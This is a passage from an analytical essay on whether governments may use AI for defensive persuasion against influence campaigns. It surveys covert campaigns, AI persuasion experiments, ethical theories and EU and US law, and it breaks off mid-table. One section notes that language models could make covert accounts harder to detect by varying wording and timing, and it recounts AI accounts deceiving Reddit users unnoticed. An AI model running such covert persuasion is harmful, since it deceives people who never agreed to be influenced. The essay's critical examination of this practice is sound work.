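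The unit continued after its exposure. In 2019 its head defended its methods before the First-tier Tribunal, which was hearing a request for documents about a radio drama, *Divided We Fall*. The drama, about Islamist and right-wing extremism, had run for twenty episodes on a local station in 2010. Its Home Office funding was publicly acknowledged, unlike that of the later campaigns. The man who requested the documents argued that this openness had not harmed the programme.

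The Home Office replied that releasing more would reveal how it worked and scare off partners. The tribunal accepted that the withheld documents showed the "operational blueprint" for such projects. It also noted that nothing in them supported the man's concerns about abuse of the unit's funding.

### What governments buy and what they use

Contracts are weak evidence of how governments use AI for persuasion. Reuters reported that in February 2024 General Dynamics IT, the contractor from the vaccine campaign, won a $493 million contract to keep providing secret influence services to the US military. The contract shows that the Pentagon intended to continue such work, but not which messages the contractor has sent or whether an AI wrote any of them.

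*Home Office's secretive anti-extremism RICU £1m deal*, from Prevent Watch, describes a British contract for monitoring and evaluating media. A government could use such a service to plan a campaign or just to follow the news, so the contract does not prove that the government bought a persuasion system.

The AI-generated faces on the accounts removed in 2022 are firmer evidence, because researchers found them in use. The faces made fake people look real, but they are not evidence that AI wrote or chose the messages.

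Current AI could correct several weaknesses that exposed those accounts. Some articles were clumsy word-for-word translations from English, supposedly independent accounts posted identical text, and three groups almost always posted in the first second of a minute. A language model would translate better and vary its wording, as an AI swarm does. The Zurich accounts also varied their timing, and according to the draft, no forum user said they suspected that an AI was writing the accounts' comments.

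AI would not have solved the earlier campaigns' main problem, which was that few people paid attention to them. The Zurich team avoided this by posting in a forum where people read replies closely and reward good ones. A government whose AI accounts joined existing discussions might also find an audience, but it would be deceiving people who had not asked anyone to change their minds.

### What exposure costs

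The most obvious harm is that people stop believing honest messages from the same source. Briant notes that many of the fake accounts repeated accurate statements that the US government was already making under its own name, and argues that hiding the source can undermine a true message. Henschke and Reed, in *Towards an Ethical Framework for Countering Extremist Propaganda Online*, likewise warn that hidden government funding may damage trust more when exposed than open funding would have.

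These are arguments rather than measurements. CAGE's *The Home Office is creating mistrust within Muslim civil society* claims that RICU has already had this effect and has undermined genuine charities, but CAGE is an advocacy group that opposes the government's programme, and it also offers no measurements.

In the trial by Smith and colleagues, trust in AI assistants fell once participants learned that a chatbot had been steering them. But that chatbot had pursued harmful goals, and people might be more forgiving of one that had told them the truth to protect them.

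Distrust could also spread to people who have deceived nobody. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether users of r/changemyview would still trust that they were talking to people. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help for online mental health support, expected that readers who knew about such a tool would doubt even human-written comments. The study did not measure whether trust fell. Some of the new doubt on Reddit would be justified, since users there had talked to bots for months without knowing.

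Covert work can also make true claims easier to dismiss as propaganda. During the protests in Kazakhstan in January 2022, the pro-Western accounts disputed Russian allegations of "foreign interference". Once the accounts were exposed as a covert foreign operation, anyone repeating the Russian allegation could cite them as evidence. The same network had used a fake person and a sham news outlet to post about China's persecution of the Uighurs. The example doesn't show how many people came to doubt the underlying facts.

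Harm to bystanders is the best-documented cost, although its size is unknown. Filipinos who needed a vaccine had no part in the dispute between Washington and Beijing. Reuters cites research showing that doubts about one vaccine often spread to others, so trust in other vaccines may also have fallen.

In Pakistan, the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. When this became known, a backlash against an unrelated polio campaign included attacks on health workers and contributed to the disease's return. The CIA was gathering intelligence rather than trying to persuade anyone, but the case shows that exposing one deception can harm people who rely on honest work in the same field.

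The weakest argument against covert counter-persuasion is that opponents will copy it, since the evidence suggests that the defenders were copying others. A former State Department official who opposed the vaccine campaign complained that "We're stooping lower than the Chinese", but China was already running fake accounts. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory also found that the pro-Western accounts used tactics familiar from earlier operations by others. A more plausible risk is that exposure lets hostile states excuse what they already do by accusing their critics of hypocrisy.

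Imitation by other researchers or private groups may be more likely. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the forum's moderators feared publication would encourage more such experiments.

### Would people listen if they knew the source?

Defenders of covert work say that some people will reject anything with a government's name on it. The Home Office told the tribunal that its target audiences were "unlikely to engage or listen to government", and the head of RICU testified that some partner organisations would alienate their core audiences if their link to the government became public. These officials have a reason to keep the practice, but their claim is plausible, because people who see the state as hostile have little reason to trust its messages.

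The evidence is mixed on how labeling a message as state-produced affects its appeal. In the RAND experiment, naming Russia as the source of its memes made them less appealing. But Russia was a foreign adversary, and people might respond better to an openly attributed message from their own government.

The openly military accounts on Twitter were popular, however, which shows that a government's name does not always drive an audience away. Comparing them with the covert accounts is not a fair test, because the two groups may have differed in age, subject or advertising.

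Studies of AI labels seem to contradict each other. Altay and Gilardi (2024), cited in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when they were true or written by humans. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

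The difference may arise because readers have to take a headline's claim on trust, so the source matters a great deal, whereas they can assess the reasons in an argument for themselves. The debunking dialogues support this explanation, since they still worked when people knew that the AI would try to change their minds.

Disclosing that a message comes from an AI could be an advantage with some audiences. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, suggests that people may find an argument more credible from an AI than from a human they would have ignored.

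A defender that discloses it is an AI can still lose part of its audience on social media. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account that identified itself as an AI and disputed claims in videos about dieting and the "manosphere", a group of online communities hostile to feminism. Some of its comments started discussions, but one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. YouTube also removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or disclosed that a bot had written them. In a more controlled setting, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot could bring new arguments into a discussion even when people knew it was an AI.

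So a defender has little to gain from hiding that an AI is speaking, at least when the AI offers arguments and evidence. Hiding a government's involvement may get people who distrust the state to listen, but they are also the most likely to feel betrayed if they find out. A government can instead pay independent groups to speak in their own words and acknowledge the funding, as one did with *Divided We Fall*. Some groups would refuse the money and some people would refuse to listen, so the government would have to accept a smaller audience.

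## When is defensive persuasion morally justified?

The main ethical accounts agree that a state may answer a hostile campaign openly and truthfully, as long as people remain free to ignore its response, and that in peacetime it may not lie to people who have done nothing wrong. They disagree about whether it may send true messages while hiding their source. AI also raises the question of whether giving people true reasons still respects their judgement when they cannot keep up with the speaker.

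### The right to defend people against manipulation

Miller (2023), in *Cognitive warfare*, treats large manipulation campaigns as a kind of attack, though one that has so far fallen short of war. His case for defence can be set out in four steps:

1. Manipulation campaigns do real harm. They weaken people's control over their own beliefs and damage institutions that depend on trust, such as electoral authorities.
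2. A state has a duty to protect its people and institutions from serious harm.
3. Defence is permissible if it is necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would work as well, and proportionate, meaning that its harm does not exceed the good it can be expected to do.
4. A state may therefore counter manipulation campaigns with measures that meet both conditions.

The first step is the hardest to establish in a particular case. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 and people's views, and nobody has shown how the TikTok campaign affected the vote in Romania. If the harm is small or unknown, proportionality allows only measures that place little burden on people. A labelled warning may qualify, but a permanent programme to change what citizens believe would need much stronger evidence.

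A measure that does not work cannot be necessary. Henschke and Reed therefore make effectiveness a moral requirement, though they admit that it is hard to demonstrate. If someone who went through a programme against extremism never turns violent, the programme may have worked, or the person may never have been dangerous.

In peacetime, Miller would let a state ban a hostile state's propaganda from domestic media and send the hostile state's population counter-narratives that are neither false nor manipulative. He would allow deception only against culpable people, such as members of the security agencies behind the propaganda campaign.

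He would relax this rule in a just war fought with weapons. A state might then be allowed to deceive innocent enemy civilians, for example about their army's chances of winning. It would have to consider what kind of harm the deception does, show that nothing less harmful would work as well, and keep the harm in proportion to the military or political aim. The exception does not allow a government to deceive its own citizens, who are the campaign's victims.

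Miller justifies banning the Russian channel RT by denying that foreigners have a right to address another country's citizens on politics through mass media. That seems to rule out the counter-narratives he defends too. He could reply that citizens jointly decide which foreigners to listen to, and that only an elected government can refuse on their behalf. But then a state must judge whether another country's government is legitimate before broadcasting there, and a hostile state can claim that its target's government is illegitimate.

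### What the audience is owed

Skerker (2023), in *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations*, starts from the rights of the people who receive the message. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a right to honest dealing. A deceiver violates it by using people's own reasoning for the deceiver's ends without their knowledge.
2. People can forfeit this right by violating the rights of others or planning to. They can also waive it by joining an activity in which deception is part of the game, such as poker or espionage.
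3. Ordinary members of the public have done neither.
4. Deceiving or manipulating them is therefore presumptively wrong, even for a just end.

"Presumptively" allows for exceptions, but Skerker expects them to be rare and to depend on reasons the state could justify to the audience. He leaves open whether a liberal state may ever do wrong for a greater good.

He turns the argument into a test simple enough for junior officers to use. They first ask whether a message is deceptive or likely to stir up emotions such as hatred. If it is, they ask whether the audience has lost its protection. Every message, honest or not, must also have a just purpose and side effects proportionate to that purpose.

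Side effects are the hardest part to judge because nobody can predict how far a story will spread, whereas military planners know roughly how far a bomb's blast will reach. Skerker gives the example of *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a document the Russian secret police forged in 1903 about a supposed Jewish world conspiracy. Extremists still use it to justify violence.

People who pass on a false accusation harm someone, which seems to weaken the third step. The users who repeated the Sydney student's name did this, but most of them probably believed the accusation. Miller sees the same difficulty with citizens who support a hostile campaign, since many are victims of propaganda and nobody can reliably tell them from those who know better. A defender who posts in public must therefore treat the whole audience as protected.

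Skerker accepts some manipulation. A US task force gave children in the Philippines comic books with stories against jihadist groups, and he thinks this was acceptable because a dry leaflet would not have held their attention. He still worries about whether anyone would have protected a teenager who stood up to a recruiter. By his account, a government could not justify extending the exception for children to adults it considers gullible, because mentally capable adults are entitled to make even bad decisions as long as they respect other people's rights.

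### Keeping the moral high ground

A state that lies to counter a manipulation campaign may lose what it was defending. *The Ethics of Countering Digital Propaganda* (Bjola, 2018) builds on this worry, arguing that a state that misleads people in the way its attacker does loses its moral authority, and with it much of its power to counter the campaign. The state needs the public and its allies to trust its word more than the attacker's, and they will do so only while it behaves as it says others should.

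Bjola names six qualities that a defender needs, grouped under three questions.

| Question | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Has it been harmed? | Truthfulness about the harm, without omissions or exaggeration; prudence in saying who is responsible |
| Is it the right body to respond? | Accountability to the public; integrity, so that its actions match its stated aims; effectiveness |
| Is the response measured? | Responsibility, which means matching the response to the harm and staying open to better relations |

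His example is Britain's response to the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian officer Sergei Skripal in England. The government set out its evidence and gave Russia a chance to explain, which helped it win its allies' support.

This argument applies to companies and charities as well as states, but it is weaker against a deception that nobody discovers. That deception would not lose the defender any support abroad, although it would still be a failure of integrity. Skerker's argument covers this case better, because on his view the lie wrongs the people who believe it even if they never find out.

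Bjola judges proportionality partly by how often a state is attacked, because the harm may take years to appear. In his account, rare attacks justify only defensive measures such as exposing the campaign. Very frequent attacks can justify action that affects innocent people, if great harm is also reasonably certain. But frequency measures the attacker's effort rather than the damage, so the case for such action must rest mainly on the likelihood of great harm.

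### The case for open state counter-speech

In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?*, the political theorist Brettschneider (2010), writing about hate groups, argues that a liberal state sometimes has a duty to persuade. A state that respects its citizens as free and equal must let them express even views that attack freedom and equality. But if it protects those views and says nothing, people may think it approves of them. The state can avoid this by separating its power to punish from its power to speak, so that it protects the speech while arguing against it.

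He calls this "democratic persuasion" and sets two limits. The state may not use threats or violate rights, so citizens must be free to reject what it tells them. It may criticise only views hostile to free and equal citizenship, not ordinary political disagreement. Someone who opposes affirmative action, for example, may have a reasonable view of what equality requires.

This duty covers only some of what influence campaigns spread. It applies to an antisemitic conspiracy theory but not to a rumour about who carried out a stabbing. Brettschneider accepts that a state may also speak on subjects where it has no duty to, such as the dangers of smoking. Most factual corrections would fall into this second category and would need another justification, such as protecting people from harm.

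Lepoutre (2019), in *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?*, argues that the state in particular should reply, because leaving the task to the people under attack is unfair and others may not take them seriously. But he also warns that a denial repeats the claim and keeps it in people's minds, and that a government's denial does this more than most because so many people hear it.

His remedy is to assert a truth that is incompatible with the falsehood, without repeating it. During the Brexit campaign, for example, officials could have publicised Britain's payments to the European Union as a share of its total spending, without mentioning the misleading figure of £350 million a week. He accepts that this does not always work, because anyone who insists that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii reminds people of the rumour that he was born in Kenya.

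The worry about denials now looks weaker. Lepoutre relies partly on a study in which a leaflet about vaccine myths backfired, but Wood and Porter's much larger tests did not support that result. The philosopher Rachel Fraser also disputes his explanation of why counter-speech fails, arguing that salience, or how prominent an idea is in people's minds, is not the cause. Lepoutre answers this objection in *Discursive optimism defended* (2023).

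His remedy also raises an ethical problem. If a message never mentions the claim it is meant to counter, readers may not realise that the government is trying to change their minds. A defender who follows his advice should therefore state the campaign's purpose where readers will see it.

### The objection from epistemic paternalism

Some people would object to defensive persuasion as epistemic paternalism, even when the message is honest. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with what people hear or think, without asking them, to improve their beliefs. These critics would argue that adults are entitled to make up their own minds, even if they get things wrong, and that a state that tries to correct them treats them as incapable of doing so.

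Stated this broadly, the objection would also rule out health warnings and public information films. A labelled warning adds to what people can read without removing anything. Courts interfere far more when they keep prejudicial evidence from a jury, and few people think this insults the jurors. The objection is stronger when the defender hides its aim, is hard to avoid, or controls what else people see.

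A state can also answer the charge of paternalism by saying that correcting a voter's false belief protects other people as well, since that belief can affect who governs them. But Henschke and Reed point out that a state that intervenes for national security treats the person as a threat, whereas one that intervenes for the person's own safety can show respect and care.

Henschke and Reed warn that a government that tries to change its citizens' beliefs may be moving towards authoritarianism. In their view, people in a liberal democracy are free to hold even extreme beliefs, and the state should intervene directly only when those beliefs pose a significant danger or cause serious offence. They want health services, charities or other bodies independent of the police, the military and the intelligence services to do the work.

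The objection is strongest when the persuasion targets an attitude such as trust in government. Officials can publish the vote-counting procedure to correct a false claim about it. But a government that benefits from being trusted is badly placed to decide how much citizens should trust its officials.

### When the listener cannot keep up

In the experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, an AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and could answer whatever the listener said without tiring. Even if every claim had been true, it is not obvious that an AI arguing like this respects the listener's judgement.

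One view is that defensive persuasion is justified when it gives people true and relevant reasons, because giving such reasons respects their judgement. A doctor knows far more than a patient, but nobody calls an honest explanation of a diagnosis manipulative. On this view, an AI that explains more patiently than any human could is a better teacher.

But Skerker describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they are free to evaluate by their usual standards, and nobody can do that for 37 claims in a few minutes. Participants in that experiment barely noticed which persuaders were making false claims, so those who changed their minds must have taken much of what they heard on trust. An honest persuader that overwhelms people with claims leads them to the right answer by a method that would have worked almost as well for a wrong one.

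Brettschneider's limits do not solve this problem. They protect citizens from punishment, but a tireless speaker can wear someone down without punishing them. In a related criticism, Fox (2016) argues that Brettschneider pays too little attention to the dangers of non-rational persuasion.

An imbalance between persuader and listener becomes a problem when the listener can't do anything about it. It is not wrong in itself, since doctors and teachers have a similar advantage. A patient can go home, think, and ask another doctor, who would recognise a bad explanation. A defensive system can offer something similar if it makes only a few claims at a time, gives its sources and the best evidence against its conclusion, and stops when the person wants to stop. It should not restart the argument the next day unless the person asks.

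Tailoring also needs a limit. Miller argues that nobody has a moral right to send millions of people individually targeted messages, based on their profiles, through channels that seem private. With a public broadcast, everyone knows who is speaking and what the rest of the audience has heard. A chatbot that gives each of a million people a different argument lacks this openness, even if it is labeled.

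This objection is convincing against a system that picks its arguments by guessing a person's age, politics or fears, but less so against one that replies to the reasons people have given it, as people do in any conversation. A government could restore some openness by publishing the facts and instructions the chatbot uses, so that others can see what it is likely to say.

These limits would make a defender only slightly less persuasive, since a single message can be about as effective as a dialogue at correcting beliefs, and personal profiles add almost nothing. Endless argument and profiling therefore fail the test of necessity, because less intrusive methods work nearly as well.

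### Four cases

The table applies each position to four kinds of defence. Most of the verdicts are inferred from the authors' principles, because the authors did not discuss these exact cases.

| Case | Defence: Miller | Audience's rights: Skerker | Moral authority: Bjola | Open state speech: Brettschneider, Lepoutre | Paternalism objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled chatbot that people choose to use | Permissible, unless it profiles users | Permissible if it does not mislead | Permissible if the operator is accountable | Permissible; a duty in some cases | Weak, because people asked |
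| Labelled warnings pushed at everyone | Permissible if necessary and proportionate | Permissible if the side effects are small | Permissible if they do not exaggerate the threat | Permissible | Moderate, because nobody asked |
| Truthful posts from accounts that hide their sponsor | Probably wrong in peacetime | Normally wrong; perhaps excusable in a closed society | Wrong | Wrong | Strong |
| Falsehoods spread to defeat a hostile campaign | Wrong, except against culpable people or in a just war | Wrong, unless the audience has lost its protection | Wrong | Wrong | Very strong |

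The chatbot passes every test because its users have agreed to hear an argument and can leave. But they have consented only to what is disclosed on the label. People who open a chatbot to check a news story have not agreed to let it try to influence their trust in the government.

Whether unsolicited warnings are justified depends more on evidence about their effects. Some of the warnings that Hoes and colleagues tested made people doubt true statements as well as false ones. A warning that does this harms people who never asked for it, so it could fail the tests of proportionality and side effects even if every word of it is true.

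### Why hidden sponsors divide the positions

Skerker bases his view of the third case on LC-Cassock, a 1960s CIA operation that printed close copies of East German magazines and distributed them in East Germany. The copies kept the usual socialist propaganda but added accurate information about the West and the failures of East German officials. Skerker says deceiving innocent readers about a source is normally wrong, but he is inclined to excuse this operation because it used deception to undo an unjust deception.

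By contrast, Skerker has few objections to Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, which identified itself and aimed to report accurately. Several communist governments blocked it, so many of their citizens could not easily hear the same facts from an open source, though they would presumably have wanted to. Even so, he asks what would have happened to East Germans who protested about corruption after reading the magazines, and whether the CIA would have protected them from the secret police.

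This excuse does not apply in a democracy, where the government can speak under its own name, so it would not cover the Home Office's hidden partners in Britain. Skerker also gives a reason to be strictest at home. A liberal state's power rests on the consent of its citizens, who cannot consent to what it conceals from them.

Skerker, Bjola and Brettschneider reach different verdicts partly because they focus on different people. Skerker asks what the reader has lost, and an East German who learned something true from a forged magazine had arguably lost little. Bjola focuses on the speaker, because a government cannot be accountable for messages it denies sending. Brettschneider argues that citizens must be able to reject the state's message, which they can hardly do if they think it came from a neighbour.

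Miller classes most covert political action as "dirty hands", meaning that the state does something wrong in itself for a greater good, which may or may not justify it overall. He would also require people with very large audiences to identify themselves when they publish political content. Both views count against using hidden accounts in peacetime, but neither rules them out in every emergency.

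Whether defensive persuasion is justified also depends on how much the message relies on the speaker's identity. Anonymity may matter little when an account posts a document that readers can check. But if the account posts "I live in this town and my neighbours are angry", the speaker's identity is the evidence, and inventing that identity makes the statement false. A sponsor who runs several accounts adds another falsehood by suggesting that many people independently agree.

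Skerker opens his paper with a case of this kind. Civilians are afraid to oppose insurgents, so a military team thousands of miles away writes posts that seem to come from people in their community. Even if everything the posts say about the insurgents is true, a civilian who speaks out because the neighbours seem to agree may find that nobody does, and could be killed for it. AI makes it much cheaper to invent such support, so "truthful posts from hidden accounts" will often not be truthful.

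Henschke and Reed offer a simpler rule, that designers should rethink any effort that can succeed only through deception. They allow that openness can sometimes mean scrutiny by an oversight body rather than immediate publication. A court or parliamentary committee could check that a secret campaign is accurate and stays within its limits, but it could not consent on behalf of the people the campaign deceives.

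### Could a defender fight fire with fire?

Supporters of deception might argue that a state which lies to another country's people has no right to complain when that country lies back. This is plausible when the lies target the state's own agents. Miller accepts a principle of reciprocity towards culpable attackers, and Skerker thinks that spies have waived their right to honest dealing. In 1943 British intelligence dressed a corpse as a marine officer and planted false invasion plans on it for German intelligence to find. Skerker approves, partly because the Germans had every reason to keep the papers secret, so the lie was unlikely to spread.

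But the argument does not extend to the public, who did not run the campaign. To justify lying to them, a defender would have to show that all of the following were true:

- the hostile campaign is doing serious harm, and the evidence is about its effects and not just its output;
- a lie would prevent much more of that harm than the truth would;
- the lie would stay with its intended audience and do little damage afterwards;
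- the benefit would outweigh the loss of trust if the lie came out;
- the defender could later justify the lie to the people who had believed it.

The second condition, that the lie be necessary, is the easiest to test, and the experiments on truth-constrained AI suggest that it isn't met. A debunking AI that could invent evidence had little or no advantage over one limited to true claims. If true claims work about as well, Miller's own principle rules out lying.

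Those experiments tested arguments with individuals, so they do not settle every case. During an invasion, a false report about where an army is heading might save lives when no true statement could. It could meet most of the conditions, because the danger is plain, the lie is needed only for a few days, and many of the people misled might later accept the reason. A dispute over an election or a vaccine is very different because the harm is uncertain, the lie can circulate for years, and the people who believe it may be the ones who suffer.

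## What may a state lawfully do?

In Europe and the United States, a state may generally answer a hostile campaign in its own name, but it needs far stronger legal grounds to remove other people's writing. American law prohibits federal agencies from disguising their messages to the domestic public. The European Union bans manipulative AI only where significant harm is likely, and the ban exempts purely military systems.

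### A design for a counter-manipulator

In May 2024 van Diggelen and colleagues brought together ten experts in Adelaide, from fields including engineering, psychology and ethics. The group mapped what an organisation must do to run an influence campaign, and then what a defender must do to counter one. The defender in their plan is a team of people and AI systems that watches social media, acts, and observes what changes. It has three main functions:

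- Shape: teach users to recognise manipulation, press platforms to adopt better rules, and monitor people, discussions and events that an attacker might exploit.
- Deter: threaten the attacker with a cyberattack or an influence campaign in return.
- Respond: detect hostile content, then slow its spread, publish an alternative narrative, label or remove posts, ban or punish their authors, or reward people who correct them.

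Only some of this is persuasion, mainly the teaching and the alternative narratives. Van Diggelen and colleagues rated the risk of most functions.

| Function | Risk | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Educating users | Medium | The lessons could themselves manipulate people |
| Slowing the spread or offering an alternative narrative | Medium | A biased AI could harm vulnerable groups |
| Rewarding good behaviour | Medium | A biased AI could favour privileged groups |
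| Gathering intelligence | Medium | Loss of privacy |
| Detecting hostile content and people | High | The system could label innocent people as offenders |
| Bans, punishments and takedowns | High | Unjust limits on free speech |
| Counter-attack | High | It could breach the laws of war, which protect civilians |

They recommend starting with medium-risk measures and using bans and takedowns only when absolutely necessary. They demand full openness to keep user education from becoming manipulation.

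Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are a first attempt, and two of the ratings are hard to defend. They rate alternative narratives as medium risk and detection as high risk, but a system has to detect a campaign before it can answer with an alternative narrative. A mistaken reply does less damage than a mistaken ban, but it can still publicly associate an innocent person with a foreign power.

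The risk rating for counter-attack is also lenient. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the enemy's manipulation an extreme risk, partly because it targets a whole population without distinguishing fighters from civilians. They rate the defender's version one step lower because its purpose is deterrence, but that purpose makes no difference to the civilians who receive the messages. A counter-attack modelled on the enemy's methods would also be hard to reconcile with the demand for openness.

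### Which rights a defensive system affects

Lahmann, Custers and Scott of Leiden University examine this proposal and similar ones under European law in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (2025). Their funding came from a Dutch programme on military AI that had itself proposed an early warning system against influence campaigns. They identify three areas of conflict.

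The first issue is privacy. A system needs data on both hostile and ordinary accounts to learn to tell them apart, so it collects information about many people who have done nothing wrong. EU data protection law requires a legal basis for this. Asking for consent would be impractical, and if many people refused, the remaining data would be skewed and the system less accurate.

The second is freedom of expression and information, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. It covers both spreading and receiving information, including information from abroad. Lahmann and colleagues argue that even a system that only monitors posts affects this right, because officials who receive an alert will feel pressure to act on it.

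The third is self-determination, a people's right to govern itself. Citizens exercise it partly by choosing their own sources, including bad ones. If the state uses AI to decide which political information is acceptable, it interferes with the process that is supposed to control the state. People may also stop making claims they are unsure of, some of which would have been true.

### Why untruth is not enough

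Under Article 10, a state can restrict expression only if the restriction

- has a basis in law;
- serves one of the aims the article lists, such as national security, public safety, health, or the reputation and rights of others;
- is necessary in a democratic society.

Correcting the public's beliefs is not on the list, so a law that banned information simply because it was false would violate the Convention, as Lahmann and colleagues point out.

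The European Court of Human Rights applied this principle in *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005). During the 1999 presidential election, a man handed out copies of a forged newspaper that falsely reported the death of President Leonid Kuchma, who was a candidate. A Ukrainian court convicted the man. The European court found that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, even though voters could have acted on the false report.

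A state can more easily restrict a false claim about an identifiable person than a vague claim that a country is corrupt and its war hopeless, because it can cite the need to protect that person's reputation. In Europe, a court considering a rumour like the one about the Sydney student would have a specific victim to protect. An influence campaign may gain more from the vague claim, however.

### When harm and origin are uncertain

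Necessity is the hardest condition to meet. A state must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. There is little evidence that influence campaigns change votes or behaviour, so a state will often be unable to show that connection.

Lahmann and colleagues use Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election to illustrate the problem. Two days before the vote, when the media had to observe a pre-election silence, a fake recording circulated in which the candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. His rival Robert Fico won, and many reports treated the recording as decisive. But Russian influence efforts in Slovakia had been under way for years, and only 18 per cent of the electorate trusted the government, so nobody can say how much the recording contributed to the result.

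Foreign origin is often just as uncertain. Many damaging political falsehoods start at home, and foreign accounts only amplify them. A system that removed everything a hostile state had amplified would also remove sincere speech by citizens with no connection to that state.

The fake recording also shows that the evidence a state needs depends on the measure it chooses. The Slovak state would have needed evidence of a serious threat before removing the recording to protect the election, but only evidence of the forgery before publishing a labelled statement that the recording was fake.

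### Acting before the evidence is complete

Under the precautionary principle in EU law, a state may act once it has identified potentially dangerous effects, even if scientists cannot yet determine the risk with enough certainty. The principle is best known from environmental and health policy, but Lahmann and colleagues think it could justify some action against influence campaigns, because the threat is plausible and its size is unknown.

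They also cite the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who warns that precaution can give regulators broad political power over speech, a power that should belong to parliaments. In response, they call for a specific law and strict proportionality. They suggest such a law could let the state use AI against a campaign only after a competent authority has declared a public crisis, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health. At other times, they would rely on large platforms' duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to manage such risks.

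This limit is sensible for takedowns but works poorly for persuasion. Prebunking has to begin before a crisis, and a rumour can do its damage in the hours an authority takes to decide whether a crisis exists. A government in a declared crisis may also face less scrutiny than usual.

Precaution also applies to the defence. Some warnings have made people doubt true statements, so a cautious state would start with small trials and stop them if they did harm.

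### Does the critique apply to adding speech?

Lahmann and colleagues list creating counter-narratives, blocking accounts and removing posts as interference with communication rights. Their argument only partly supports including counter-narratives. They object that the state would sort content into good and bad in order to restrict the bad, but a labelled reply restricts nothing, since the original post stays up and its author can answer.

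Read literally, the proposal would require an electoral authority to wait for a declared crisis before using a chatbot to correct a false polling date, and that delay would not protect anyone's freedom of expression.

In the United States, the government speech doctrine allows a government to express its own views without giving equal space to opposing ones. But in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech that the government dislikes.

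The critique is stronger when added speech comes with something else:

- Surveillance. A chatbot that waits for questions needs no file on anyone, but a system that hunts for posts to answer has to monitor the public.
- Pressure on individuals. A correction on an official website is aimed at nobody in particular. A government bot that replies under a private citizen's post singles that person out, and others may decide to say less.
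- Control over what people see. If a platform promotes the state's replies and demotes the posts they answer, the state is restricting speech indirectly.
- Concealment. Citizens cannot challenge a message in court if they do not know that it came from the state.

Concealment may also violate the right to hold opinions without interference, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects and to which the UN Human Rights Committee allows no exceptions. If hidden manipulation by a state counts as interference, no crisis can justify it. However, the committee's clearest statements concern coercion, and how far the right protects people from covert persuasion is unsettled.

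### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including some kinds of manipulation. All of these conditions must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
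4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An openly labelled debunking chatbot that gives accurate information does not meet the ban's first condition, so it is not banned. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission similarly describes a system that persuades lawfully as one that is open about its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information for themselves.

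The fourth condition leaves a large gap in the ban. The Commission says the ban does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and their health improves. Tegan Cohen's film with hidden images of diseased lungs was also manipulative in this way. A state system that secretly steered people towards true beliefs could probably escape the ban by the same reasoning.

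The Commission also exempts training exercises that send people fake phishing messages without warning. A prebunking campaign that showed people harmless fake propaganda before revealing the trick would be similar. By contrast, a covert campaign that frightened people away from an effective vaccine during an epidemic could easily meet the harm condition.

But the ban might not apply if the armed forces ran that campaign, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. If a health ministry used the same system for civilian purposes, the Act would apply to that use.

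Countering foreign interference in an election could plausibly count as national security, which the EU's Court of Justice says includes protecting a country's political structures from serious destabilisation. The court has also held that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. An article on the German law blog Verfassungsblog therefore predicts disputes over the AI Act's national security exclusion and over the line between national and public security. Systems outside the Act are still subject to the European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions.

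The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since that August. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement. An amending law of July 2026 left the ban in place. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, it also added two prohibitions, in force since 2 December 2026, that concern sexual material rather than persuasion.

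### What EU law requires a defender to disclose

Other parts of EU law may matter more to a defender. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbots to make clear that people are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The July amendments postponed a duty for older systems to mark AI-generated content, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the delay does not cover chatbots.

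Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label is not required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A government could therefore omit the label if its staff checked every AI-written post and it took editorial responsibility for them.

These duties require disclosing that an AI is speaking, but not who operates it or what it is meant to achieve. A bot could comply with them while the facts that matter most for trust stay hidden.

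EU law also restricts the targeting of online political advertising. It forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions, and it allows targeting only with data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. If a government's paid warnings counted as political advertising, the government could not target voters by their inferred beliefs.

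### American limits on propaganda at home

American law looks mainly at who pays for a message and whether the public can tell. Three provisions matter most.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
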